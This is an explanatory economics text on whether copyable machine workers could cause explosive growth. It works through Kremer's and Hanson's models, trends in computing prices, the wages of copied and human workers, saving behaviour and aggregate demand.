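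Growth economists treat a prediction of infinite output at a finite date as a sign that the model stops applying before then. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy lists this prediction among the standard objections to such models. The supply of possible inventions may be finite, in which case b eventually rises without limit and technology stops improving. Land may also become harder to replace as everything else becomes abundant.

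The explosive condition roughly indicates when acceleration would end. As land becomes scarcer, its share of income rises, and growth stops accelerating when that share reaches q. If q is 0.32 and the elasticity of substitution between land and other inputs is 0.5, accumulating copies and equipment can raise output about 6-fold before land's share reaches q, not counting the direct contribution of better technology. If the elasticity is 0.8, it can raise output about 1,700-fold. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation in the near future would still bring a substantial period of accelerating growth.

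In the 73-year example, output must also expand enormously before growth becomes extremely fast. After twelve doublings, output is 4,096 times its starting level. At today's energy use per unit of output, the economy would then need most of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface, yet its next doubling would still take about 20 months. Output would have to double more than thirty times before it was doubling every month. Research feedback that starts from a ten-year doubling time is therefore unlikely to lead to monthly doubling unless it also vastly reduces the energy used per unit of output.

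### What history can say about acceleration

The most direct evidence for the feedback loop would be an earlier case of it, and Michael Kremer proposed one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which covers one million BC to 1990. For most of that time, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. Trammell and Korinek show that this is the same model with people in place of machines. Labor was reproducible, land was fixed, and growth accelerated because new ideas more than made up for the scarcity of land.

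The broad record fits this account. According to Open Philanthropy, the growth rate of world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. David Roodman, then Davidson's colleague, fitted a simple accelerating curve to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC. It fits them well and reaches infinity by 2047.

Kremer's mechanism also explains why growth stopped accelerating after the demographic transition, when higher output no longer led to a larger population. Income per person in the leading economies has since grown by about 2 percent a year, with no sign of speeding up. Copied labor would restore the link between output and population, because factories would use some of the output to make more workers.

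Ben Garfinkel disputes this reading of the past in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He questions whether the data on the distant past are reliable and how well they fit a gradual acceleration. Figures for population and output thousands of years ago are reconstructions, and small changes in them can alter the apparent path of growth. The growth rate could also have risen in a few jumps, such as with the arrival of farming and industry, and stayed fairly steady in between. That pattern would show that growth can speed up, but not that continuous feedback from output to ideas caused it.

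The argument about copied labor does not depend entirely on this dispute, because the estimates of q come from modern research and the land share comes from modern income data. Better historical data would mainly show whether the equations hold over long periods and large changes in scale. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the idea-based account moderately strong evidence, partly because it also explains why growth never went far above the fastest possible growth of human populations. They give some weight to rival theories in which institutions matter more than the number of people having ideas.

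### How likely researchers think an explosion is

Forecasts differ widely, partly because forecasters consider different questions. In an expert survey that Davidson discusses in a report for Open Philanthropy, every participant thought it at least 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100. Davidson gives this result limited weight because the organizers showed participants growth data only for the twentieth century, did not mention advanced AI and did not ask about extreme outcomes.

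Davidson concluded that growth above 30 percent a year by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. Erdil and Besiroglu report his tentative probability as 30 percent, given sufficiently advanced AI. Their own estimate, also conditional on AI that can do most or all jobs, is "about as likely as not," which they define as 33 to 66 percent. They consider anything below 20 percent unreasonably low.

Erdil and Besiroglu's treatment of fixed factors shows how much these numbers depend on judgment. World growth has sped up about thirtyfold since early farming, and one new bottleneck, slow population growth, appeared in that time. A simple statistical rule based on that record gives a 40 percent chance that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold again. Erdil and Besiroglu then lower the figure to between 10 and 33 percent, because measured returns to labor and capital are well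 above the 0.68 that their condition requires. One past bottleneck is very little evidence for such a rule, and the adjustment is not based on a formula.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Better chips, for instance, allow more experiments on software. This technological feedback adds to the economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two feedbacks together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

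In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, the four economists assume that machines do all software research and 5 percent of research elsewhere. Output becomes infinite within six years, whereas automated research alone cannot sustain growth when q is one third. The results differ because software and chips have improved much faster for a given research effort than the economy as a whole. The simulation's result also depends on recent trends in a young industry continuing through an enormous expansion. Davidson and colleagues find that the result holds despite bottlenecks, as long as machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

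Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating at about 50 percent, compared with 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. These are judgments about AI progress, not world output. Of these three feedback loops, producing more chips is the closest to copying labor, because it builds more of the hardware that workers run on.

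## Hanson's 2001 model of growth with machine workers

Copied labor could also make growth very fast without any speed-up in research, as long as hardware keeps getting cheaper, because the same investment would then buy more workers every year. Hanson built his 2001 paper around this effect and predicted a doubling time of 18 months. The first version, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), had already concluded that growth rates "could easily rise by an order of magnitude or more."

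Most of the increase comes from an assumption about computer prices, not from copying workers. The model is not an AK model.

### Inputs, prices and interest

Hanson starts from a Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ, where L = H + U

Labor, L, is human labor, H, plus the labor of machine workers, U. A machine worker can be an emulation or any other computer intelligent enough to do a person's job. M now stands for ordinary computers, which help workers without replacing them, and K stands for all other capital. K includes education and training, so the exponent on labor covers only raw labor and is well below the usual two thirds.

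Computers have their own term because their prices have long fallen much faster than other prices. Machine workers are computers too, so a unit of either costs the same amount of output, P. This price falls at a steady rate p, while general technology, A, and the human population grow at fixed rates. All three rates are set outside the model.

The exponents add up to less than one, so doubling every input less than doubles output. Hanson chose diminishing returns to rule out growth that accelerates without limit. He considered this conservative because growth theorists often favor constant or increasing returns.

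He also assumes that the interest rate stays constant while the economy grows steadily. An investor in ordinary capital needs to earn only this interest rate. The owner of a computer must also make up for its loss of value as new ones get cheaper, so a computer has to earn

(interest rate + p) × P

a year. If the interest rate is 7 percent and computer prices halve every two years, p is about 35 percent, and a machine worker that costs $100,000 must earn about $42,000 a year at first. Building one pays only if it costs less than about 2.4 years of a human worker's wages. If prices were constant, the limit would be about 14 years of wages.

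Falling prices therefore give investors a reason to wait, but they also make machine workers affordable much sooner. In the earlier example, where only wages changed, a copy that cost 100 times too much took about 230 years to become worthwhile. With prices halving every two years and wages rising as in Hanson's main example, it takes about 12 years.

Hanson makes the model easier to solve by assuming that capital never wears out and that factories can instantly produce any kind of capital and put it to use. He also assumes that every kind of capital takes the same mix of inputs to make, so machine workers can do all the work of building more machine workers.

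### Deriving the growth rate

The growth equation follows from adding up what each input contributes. Let g be the growth rate of output, a that of general technology and n that of the human population. In a Cobb-Douglas function, each input contributes its own growth rate times its exponent:

g = a + α × growth of L + β × growth of K + γ × growth of M

With a constant interest rate, each unit of ordinary capital must keep earning the same amount. Its marginal product is β × Y/K, so ordinary capital K must grow at the same rate g as output Y. The price of a computer falls at rate p, so each computer has to earn less each year, and investors buy enough computers for their number to grow at g + p.

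Before anyone builds machine workers, labor grows at the rate n. Substituting the three growth rates and solving for g gives

g = (a + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

Once machine workers are worth building, they must earn the same return as ordinary computers. Wages then fall along with computer prices, and total labor grows at g + p, as the number of computers does. The equation becomes

g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − α − β − γ)

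Machine workers change the growth rate in two ways. The falling price of computers is now weighted by labor's exponent plus that of ordinary computers. The denominator of the growth-rate formula also shrinks, because investment can now increase labor.

In the main example, the exponents are 0.25 for labor, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for ordinary computers. The human population grows by 1.5 percent a year and general technology improves by 1 percent. Computer prices halve every two years, so p is 0.347. Before machine workers,

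g = (0.01 + 0.00375 + 0.00693) / 0.48 = 4.3 percent

and output doubles every 16 years. With machine workers,

g = (0.01 + 0.0936) / 0.23 = 45 percent

and output doubles every 18 months. The number of machine workers grows even faster, by the sum of 45 and 35 percent, which means doubling about every ten months.

Some of the simplifications do not affect these growth rates. If capital wore out at a constant rate, each unit would have to earn more, but the required earnings would change over time just as before. A fixed delay between paying for a machine and using it has a similar effect. Both wear and delay lower the level of output without changing its long-run growth rate. The equation therefore does not account for how quickly factories can build machines, which is the main limit on growth in Binder's industry model.

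Faster growth requires a higher interest rate and much more saving, although the interest rate does not appear in the equation either. If investors have the logarithmic preferences that Hanson gives as an example and discount the future by 3 percent a year, the interest rate rises from about 7 to 48 percent, and the share of output invested rises from 31 to 73 percent. The transition would be slower if savers responded less strongly to high returns.

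Hanson recognized that such rapid growth might look too far from experience to take seriously. In its defense, he cited his 1998 projection from the history of world growth, which gave a median date of around 2025 for the economy to start doubling every one to two years. He attached large uncertainties to the projection, and no such shift had happened by the end of 2025.

### Where the tenfold rise comes from

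Calculating the same example with constant computer prices separates the effect of machine workers from that of cheaper hardware.

| | Without machine workers | With machine workers |
|---|---|---|
| Constant computer prices | 2.9% (24 years) | 4.3% (16 years) |
| Prices halve every two years | 4.3% (16 years) | 45% (18 months) |

(Growth of output, as a continuous rate per year, with the doubling time.)

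Machine workers alone add 1.5 percentage points to growth and cheaper computers alone add 1.4, but together they add 42. Of the 45 percent growth in the last cell, about 41 points come from falling computer prices and the other 4 from general technology.

Falling computer prices contribute 1.4 points without machine workers, and adding machine workers raises that contribution about 28-fold. The exponent applied to computer prices rises from 0.02 to 0.27, a factor of 13.5. The smaller denominator, which reflects the extra investment funded by higher output, roughly doubles the effect.

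Growth under Hanson's assumptions, unlike growth in an AK economy, would stop if technology and prices never changed, because the exponents on everything that investment can increase add up to only 0.77. In effect, fixed factors have a share of 23 percent, far above the present share of natural resources.

Halving the cost of a copy once makes growth permanently faster in an AK economy, but in Hanson's equation long-run growth depends on how fast the price falls, not on its level. Cheaper copies raise output, but growth then returns to its old rate unless prices keep falling.

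Rapid growth therefore lasts only as long as hardware keeps improving. If computer prices fell a thousandfold over about 20 years, as the assumed pace implies, and then stopped falling, output would grow roughly 7,900-fold, or 13 doublings. Growth would then drop back towards 4.3 percent a year. The expansion would come from the improvements in hardware, not from copying workers as such.

Erdil and Besiroglu summarize the result as growth rising to about the rate at which computing improves. The two rates are close only because of the exponents in the main example. Falling prices contribute their own rate multiplied by

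(α + γ) / (1 − α − β − γ)

which is 1.2 in the main example. If the exponents are 20 percent higher, the multiplier is 4.3. Hanson tried this case, lowering the growth of general technology so that growth before machine workers stayed about the same. Output then doubles in under six months. With constant computer prices, growth in this case would still be only about 4.5 percent, so the higher exponents magnify the effect of cheaper hardware instead of replacing it.

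Erdil and Besiroglu's model of a growing stock of digital workers produces fast growth from the opposite assumptions, constant hardware prices and constant returns to scale. If hardware costs $15,000 per worker and people save at least about 20 percent of output, output grows by more than 30 percent a year. They find that delays of a few years in building the hardware reduce growth only slightly. Hanson's example allows copies to cost more and does not require constant returns, but it does require prices to keep falling.

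Later growth theorists have mostly kept other parts of the 2001 paper. Trammell and Korinek credit it for the idea that rising wages will eventually make machine workers profitable, and they follow it in using a Cobb-Douglas function for fixed factors. The simplified version in their earlier survey assumes that better technology makes equipment and robots more productive at the same rate, so it leaves out the difference between computers and other capital that produces most of the increase in growth in Hanson's model.

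### Human-only services and learning by doing

Hanson tested how much the result depends on particular assumptions. In one variation, people choose how much to work, weighing consumption, leisure and the satisfaction of working. They spend a constant share of their time working before machine workers arrive, and a lower constant share once wages have become negligible. This variation does not change the long-run growth rates.

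Another variation reserves some services for human workers, perhaps because being served by a real person has status value. If these services have an exponent of 0.05, a fifth of labor's original 0.25, output grows 31 percent a year with machine workers, doubling every 27 months. Output has no ceiling here, unlike in the models of partial automation with a task elasticity below 1.

A much more dramatic variation makes progress depend on experience. In the main example, technology improves and computer prices fall at fixed rates however large the economy is. With learning by doing, general technology instead rises with the total amount the economy has ever produced, and computer prices fall with the total use of computers so far:

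A ∝ (total past output)^φ and P ∝ (total past computer use)^(−ψ)

This creates the same kind of feedback as research that grows with the economy. During steady growth, general technology improves at φ × g. Computer prices fall at ψ times the growth of computer use, which is g + p, so p equals g × ψ/(1 − ψ). Putting both into the growth equation gives

g = αn / (1 − β − φ − γ/(1 − ψ))

α is the exponent on work that people still do, and γ covers all work done by computers. With φ at 0.23 and ψ at 0.89, the equation reproduces the old 16-year doubling time. At these values, each doubling of past output improves general technology by 17 percent, and each doubling of past computer use cuts the price of computers by 46 percent.

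In this economy, even slight automation greatly speeds up growth. If machine workers take over enough work to lower α from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time falls to 13 months, compared with 14 years in the version with fixed rates of progress. Once machines take over just 4 percent of human labor's original contribution, α reaches 0.24 and the denominator is no longer positive. Steady growth is then impossible, and growth keeps accelerating.

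That figure is so low because Hanson chose φ and ψ to attribute *all* past progress to experience. But computers may also have become cheaper because of advances, such as those in physics, that would have happened anyway. If half of each trend had nothing to do with experience, machines would have to take over about 77 percent of labor's contribution before steady growth became impossible. Full automation would still make growth accelerate, but a few percent of automation would no longer cause an explosion. Hanson treated the variation as a demonstration and kept fixed rates of progress for his main conclusions.

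### Taking over one job after another

In the simplest model, computers become worth using for all human jobs at once. Hanson's second model instead has a continuous range of jobs, ordered by how much better people are at them than computers. Both people and computers can do any job, but it is cheapest to give computers the jobs where the human advantage is smallest. As computers get cheaper, the border between machine and human jobs moves up the range. The growth equation keeps its form, but its exponents on human and machine labor change as the border moves.

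The next table applies this model to the main example, with a total exponent of 0.27 for all jobs. Ordinary computers initially do about 7 percent of these jobs.

| Share of jobs done by computers | Growth if computer prices halve every two years | Growth with constant prices |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| 25% | 8.4% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 16% | 3.3% |
| 75% | 27% | 3.7% |
| 100% | 45% | 4.3% |

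As prices fall, growth nearly quadruples by the time computers do half of all jobs. In Jones and Tonetti's projections, by contrast, weak links hold growth back until very late because tasks are harder to substitute for one another than in Hanson's model.

Growth is even faster while the border is moving, because each job that passes to computers brings in an input that is getting cheaper. If computers took over an eighth of all jobs each year, this would add about 9 percentage points to growth at the halfway mark. Hanson's equation also has a term that slows growth when the human advantage at the border rises quickly. This term appears to be a mistake, because differentiating his production function gives only the term that speeds up growth.

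The transition to machine workers could be quick. In Hanson's example, people's advantage over computers is three times as large at the job three quarters of the way along the range as at the job one quarter of the way along. Computers then go from doing 25 percent of jobs to 75 percent in four years if their prices halve every two years and output per person grows by an average of 22 percent a year. Even if output per person kept growing at the old rate of about 2.8 percent, the change would take less than six years. With constant computer prices and growth of 2 percent, it would take about 110 years. Falling computer prices are the main cause of both the fast automation and the fast growth.

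Hanson's third model separates hardware from software. Each job needs either a person with training or hardware with software. Only hardware gets cheaper quickly, while software and training cost as much as other capital. Computers first replace people in the jobs that depend least on software, and people keep the jobs where training matters most.

Hanson concludes that his results are robust to this change. The equation keeps its form, but the growth rate can change a great deal because only the hardware share of machine labor benefits from falling prices. If half of labor's 0.25 went to software that never got cheaper, growth with full automation would be 26 percent instead of 45, and output would double every 2.6 years. Hanson notes that the model could represent cheaper software by letting the human advantage shrink over time, which would speed growth up again. The division between hardware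 and software is also less clear for emulations, since their main software is the scan, which costs almost nothing to copy.

### Have computers kept getting cheaper?

The research group Epoch AI calculates how much computing performance buyers of AI chips have received per dollar since 2023. It divides the combined performance of the chips sold each quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount buyers spent on them. Between 2023 and 2025, performance per dollar rose by 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval 36 to 66 percent), doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page updated in November 2026, gives the same rate.

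Epoch's trend implies that the price falls by 33 percent a year, slightly faster than the 29 percent implied by Hanson's assumption that it halves every two years. With that trend in the equation, the economy in the main example would grow by 51 percent a year and double every 16 months. The confidence interval corresponds to doubling times of 13 to 21 months.

Three years is a short period, and the improvement was uneven. Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled yearly as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. A longer comparison gives a similar trend. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016, a doubling about every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found that performance per dollar doubled more slowly, every 2.5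 years for all graphics processors and every 2.1 years for those used in machine learning. Even with a doubling every 2.5 years, output in Hanson's example would double every 22 months.

Official price statistics, however, show that the decline in computer prices slowed after 1998. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Private Domestic Investment* series tracks the price of the computers and related equipment that businesses buy. In 1998, when Hanson wrote the first version of his paper, this price fell by 25.7 percent, close to his assumption. The index was almost the same in 2025 as in 2011.

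Other prices rose over those years, so computers did become cheaper relative to other goods, and the model uses this relative price. If it fell by 2.5 percent a year, Hanson's equation gives growth of about 7 percent a year with machine workers. Switching from one measure of computing prices to the other therefore changes the predicted doubling time from 16 months to almost ten years.

Epoch's measure suits an emulated worker better than the official index does, because running a brain model takes a great deal of raw computation and the official index covers everything from laptops to printers. But it probably overstates how fast the price of a complete worker would fall. It uses the peak performance on a chip's specification sheet, which real programs may not reach, and the price of the chip or module without the rest of the server. A machine worker also needs memory, electricity, a building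 and often a body. If only half the cost of a worker fell as fast as chip prices, the rest would soon make up most of the total, and the price of a worker would fall more and more slowly.

For AI workers that are not emulations, better software can cut costs much faster than better chips can. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has fallen about five- to tenfold a year. If the price of machine workers fell fivefold every year, output in the main example would double about every four months. But the benchmark result is about the price of matching what earlier models could already do. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models, so the cost of a machine worker that can do every job may not have fallen nearly as fast.

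In Hanson's main example, computer prices also keep falling no matter how many machine workers people order. Recent computing prices have not fallen so steadily. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Final Sales of Computers to Domestic Purchasers* index rose at an annual rate of 13.9 percent in the first quarter of 2026. KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* reports that the cloud company Nebius announced in September that it would charge 17 to 21 percent more for renting selected Nvidia chips, its second increase in three months. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply by late November.

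Such swings reflect shortages and gluts more than the cost of making chips, so they are weak evidence about the long-run trend. They do show that supply can lag behind demand, which the assumption of instant production ignores. An economy whose machine workforce doubled every ten months would need chip factories, power stations and memory plants to expand at least as fast, and any that fell behind would push up the price of new workers.

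## Wages, upkeep and saving when workers are copied

As long as a machine worker earns more than it costs to keep, investors have a reason to build another. This incentive determines the wages of copied workers and of any person who does the same work. It also determines who receives the income that funds further growth.

### What a copied worker earns

In Hanson's model, a machine worker has to earn the interest on its hardware and make up for the yearly fall in hardware prices. Wear, energy and maintenance add to the cost. With P for the price of the hardware, competition therefore pushes the wage to

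wage = (interest rate + wear + yearly price fall) × P + energy and maintenance

Suppose the hardware for an emulated accountant costs $60,000, the same as a human accountant's yearly pay. Interest is 10 percent a year, wear is 5 percent, hardware prices fall 35 percent a year, and energy and maintenance cost $3,000 a year. At the human wage, the copy earns $57,000 a year after energy and maintenance, and its hardware loses $24,000 in value. The remaining $33,000 is a return of 55 percent, far above the 10 percent investors can get elsewhere, so they order more copies. Each added copy lowers the marginal product of accounting work, and so the wage. Investors stop when the wage reaches $33,000, because the return is then 10 percent.

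| Years from now | Hardware price | Interest, wear and price fall | Energy and maintenance | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $3,000 | $33,000 |
| 2 | $30,000 | $15,000 | $3,000 | $18,000 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $7,500 | $3,000 | $10,500 |
| 10 | $1,900 | $940 | $3,000 | $3,900 |

Copies also compete with one another. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows that when AI capital can perfectly replace workers, adding more of it lowers both its rent and the human wage. A company that owned the only good scan could avoid this by limiting the number of copies, but only until someone else scanned another worker who could do the same job.

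Fast growth raises a copy's wage because it comes with high interest rates. At the 48 percent interest rate in Hanson's example of an economy with machine workers, the same accountant would have to earn about $56,000 in the first year.

### More copies, less income for each

In that example, output grows at 45 percent a year and the number of machine workers at 80 percent. After ten years, output is 90 times its starting level and there are about 2,900 times as many machine workers. Output per machine worker and wages have both fallen to 1/32 of their starting levels.

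Hanson calls this result Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until incomes are barely enough to live on. A copy needs only hardware and energy, so it can live on much less than a person. Wages could therefore fall below what a human needs to survive. Barnett (2025) also raises this possibility in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. In the accountant example, someone who needed $12,000 a year could not live on the wage after four years.

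But human incomes need not fall. They grow with output if people keep a constant share of all capital, including the machine workers' hardware or loans to those workers. In Hanson's example, average human income rises about 78-fold in ten years. People who own no capital and live on wages get none of this increase.

Wages keep falling only if hardware keeps getting cheaper. In the c = 1 economy, where the price of a copy is constant, the number of copies eventually grows only as fast as output. Wages drop once, when copying begins, and then stay level.

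### Ricardo's machine and Samuelson's robots

The English economist David Ricardo described a similar conflict between wages and profits. According to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), he told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. They also report that the real wages of handloom weavers more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Ricardo retracted his 1819 claim in "On Machinery," a chapter he added in 1821 to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

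His example is a capitalist who pays £13,000 a year in wages. The workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which leaves a profit of £2,000. One year, half of the workers build a machine instead, so the capitalist ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. After consuming his usual £2,000, he has only £5,500 left to pay workers. With the machine he still makes a profit of £2,000, but more than half of the workers lose their jobs.

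Ricardo's second case is closer to copied labor. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that the food that supports fifty of them could instead feed horses that would produce more than those men do. The farmer gains by switching, and the fifty men lose unless the extra income is enough to employ them elsewhere.

Ricardo expected the harm from machines to be temporary, because higher profits would lead to more saving and eventually to more hiring. One of his reasons for not discouraging machinery was that "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men" and that making it also takes human labor. In an economy where copies can do every job, they can make and run the machinery without human labor.

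In *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery*, Samuelson (1988) confirmed that an invention can lower both wages and total output. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell had thought this impossible in an efficient market, and Samuelson used an example with robots to refute him. Like Ricardo, Samuelson assumed that the labor supply adjusts until wages are at subsistence level. When a machine reduces the demand for workers, the population shrinks. Rent and interest rise, but total wages fall by more.

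Copied workers fit the subsistence assumption well, since their numbers adjust until their pay just covers their upkeep. But in this case the number of workers grows, so total output rises.

### What happens to human wages

An emulation is a perfect substitute for a person, so both earn the same wage for the same work. In the c = 1 economy, this wage is 0.32 units of output a year, compared with 0.67 before copying. In general, the ratio of the new wage to the present one is B × c, where B is output per unit of capital. The table shows this ratio for several values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and equipment.

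| σ | c = 1 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 7% |
| 1 | 48% | 22% |

Wages fall because savers buy copies, leaving human workers with less equipment each than before. If copying instead becomes profitable because human wages have slowly risen to the cost of a copy, wages do not drop at that point, but further investment no longer raises them.

In Trammell and Korinek's model, wages then grow at the rate of technical progress minus α times the rate at which robot prices fall, where α is the exponent on equipment. If technology improves by 1 percent a year and robot prices halve every two years, wages fall by about 11 percent a year. They fall more slowly than in Hanson's model because cheaper robots raise the return on all capital, and each robot has to earn that return.

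Philip Trammell argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025) that in an economy with constant returns to scale, people could still be paid well for work that a robot could do with a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a kilowatt-hour can do valuable work, its owner can charge a lot for it. Cheap robot labor would keep wages low in a single industry, where the price of electricity can be taken as given. It would also keep them low across the economy if land or another natural resource is scarce, because each additional robot then leaves less of it for everyone else.

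If machines are only close substitutes for people, human wages can rise a great deal. Trammell gives the example

Y = (√(A × K) + √(B × L))²

where K is capital, L is labor, and A and B here stand for their productivity. With A, B and L all equal to 1, raising K from 1 to 10,000 raises the wage from 2 to 101, although labor's share of income falls from 50 to 1 percent. A 5 percent land share would not prevent wages from rising in this way, by Trammell and Korinek's condition, unless the elasticity of substitution between people and machines was above 20. For emulations, the complementarity would have to come from something other than ability, such as customers' preference for biological humans.

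Even then, capital may move away from the equipment that people use. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy where some production needs only robots and the rest combines people with equipment. Owners move capital between the two until it earns the same return in both. If equipment has an exponent of one third in the production function, making robot-only production four times as productive cuts the equipment people work with to an eighth and halves their wages. Technology that helps human workers would have to improve at least half as fast as robot technology to keep wages from falling.

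Restrepo (2025) concludes more optimistically in *We Won't be Missed* that total wages never fall below their level before AI if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Workers could always withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so an efficient market has to pay them at least as much. In his model, wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labor's share of income still goes to zero.

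This argument fails in the baseline economy because workers also need equipment. If the 100 workers withdrew, they would produce 100 units a year using 300 units of capital, which could earn 144 units a year elsewhere. Restrepo acknowledges that other scarce inputs weaken the argument, but says the total of wages and income from those inputs would still rise. In the c = 1 economy, wages fall from 67 to 32 units, while income from the original capital rises from 33 to 144, if owners can freely convert it to new uses. A worker who owned capital worth about 1.4 years of the original wage would break even.

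Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are less confident that workers would gain. They note that wages have tended to fall when automation has taken over the most expert parts of a job. The owners of AI might also gain enough political power that workers would no longer receive their marginal product.

### How much people save when returns are high

A copy whose pay only covers its hardware and energy cannot save. Human wages also become a negligible share of income, so nearly all saving has to come from the owners of capital. Growth from investment is the saving rate times output per unit of capital, minus depreciation, so it depends on how much these owners save when returns are very high.

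A higher return could make savers save more, because each unit saved buys more later, or less, because they can afford a comfortable future with less saving. Economists weigh the two effects with the Euler equation, which describes a saver who cannot gain by moving consumption from one year to another.

It uses two measures of preferences. The first, impatience, is the yearly rate at which people discount future satisfaction. The second, η, is the percentage by which the value of an extra unit of consumption falls when consumption rises by 1 percent. When η is 1.5, doubling someone's consumption reduces that value by about 65 percent.

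A saver who gives up a unit of consumption earns the return, r. The satisfaction from consuming the proceeds later is lower because of impatience, and because the saver will be richer by then. These losses just offset the return when

r = impatience + η × growth of consumption

and therefore

growth of consumption = (r − impatience) / η

*GATE* (2025), an Epoch AI model of automation, sets impatience at 5 percent, with a range of 3 to 7 percent, and η at 1.5. The value of η draws on a review of 2,735 estimates, whose average for the United States implies an η of about 1.7. *GATE* uses a lower value because households in richer countries appear more willing to shift consumption over time.

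In the c = 1 economy, capital returns 43 percent a year after depreciation. With *GATE*'s preferences, consumption grows by 25 percent a year. In the long run, output and capital must also grow by 25 percent a year, which requires saving 63 percent of output. The next table keeps impatience at 5 percent and varies η.

| η | Saving rate | Long-run growth (continuous rate per year) | Saving rate as returns become extremely high |
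|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 38% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 63% | 25% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 37% | 13% | 33% |
| 5 | 26% | 7.6% | 20% |

As returns rise, the saving rate approaches 1/η, so it doesn't fall to zero for any fixed η. Trammell and Korinek draw the same conclusion for an economy where improving technology keeps raising returns. A falling saving rate can stop growth from accelerating only if η rises without limit, and quickly enough, as people get richer. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) proves that in a model where output becomes infinite at a finite date, the saving rate stays above a positive minimum as that date approaches.

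The estimates of η come from how people respond to ordinary interest rates, so a saving rate of 63 percent is a large extrapolation. But even an η of 5, more than three times *GATE*'s figure, still gives fast growth of 7.6 percent a year without any new technology.

### When owners might not save enough

In the c = 1 economy, saving has to exceed about 10 percent of output to offset depreciation. Three conditions could keep saving below that level or substantially slow growth.

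Extreme impatience is one. Growth would stop if owners discounted the future by 43 percent a year, but *GATE*'s range ends at 7 percent.

Fear of losing the investment has a similar effect, which could be much larger. An owner who expects a 20 percent chance each year that war or confiscation will wipe out an investment treats the return as roughly 20 percentage points lower. With the preferences assumed in *GATE*, this would cut growth from 25 to 12 percent a year and the saving rate to about 36 percent. A 38 percent annual risk would end growth. An economy that was replacing its whole workforce might well be unstable enough for such fears to matter.

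Third, saving depends on who owns the capital. Trammell and Korinek cite models in which retirees, who have little reason to put off consumption, hold most of it. Retirees normally sell their assets to younger people who save from their wages, but those wages may have collapsed. If the owners consumed more than nine tenths of their income, the capital stock would shrink.

But Trammell and Korinek also cite evidence that people who live mainly on capital income now save more than people who live mainly on wages. A shift of income from labor to capital would then raise saving. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines when owners' saving alone can sustain investment. In the baseline economy before copying, owners would have to save 45 percent of their income just to replace worn-out capital. With copying at c = 1, they would have to save only about 10 percent.

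Differences in patience also matter more when returns are high. Suppose two groups start with equal capital in the c = 1 economy, and one saves 63 percent of its income while the other saves 20 percent. After ten years, the first group owns 89 percent of the capital. The overall saving rate therefore moves toward that of the thriftiest owners, unless taxes or inheritance keep redistributing the capital.

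Households might also save more to compete for future AI labor. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that expect this labor to go to people in proportion to their wealth, so each saves more to get a larger share. Because they all do this, total saving rises without increasing anyone's share.

### Who would buy the output?

One objection is that factories would have no customers if wages collapsed. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives a modern version of it. In the paper's basic model, workers spend part of their wages on one sector's products, while the owners of that sector's firms spend nothing there. Each job that a firm automates therefore reduces the sector's sales. The firm keeps all the savings on wages but bears only part of the lost sales, so it has too little reason to limit automation.

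That model covers one sector and leaves out what the owners do with their money. If they buy other goods, the industries that make them gain customers. If they invest, they buy power stations, computers and bodies for new workers, which also have to be produced. With a saving rate of 63 percent, almost two thirds of the economy's output is capital goods. Ricardo asked of his own example, "by whom would the cloth be demanded?", and answered that production would move to whatever people with money wanted.

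Growth models cannot test whether this shift would go smoothly, because they assume that it does. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) acknowledges this limitation. Its model keeps output at the economy's capacity and sets saving equal to investment, so mass layoffs can never cause a recession. In reality, displaced workers could cut their spending before owners found enough projects to invest in, which could cause a slump. This is more likely when automation replaces workers without creating many good investments. When copying begins in the c = 1 economy, a new copy returns 100 percent a year, so a shortage of capital goods would be more likely than a shortage of buyers.

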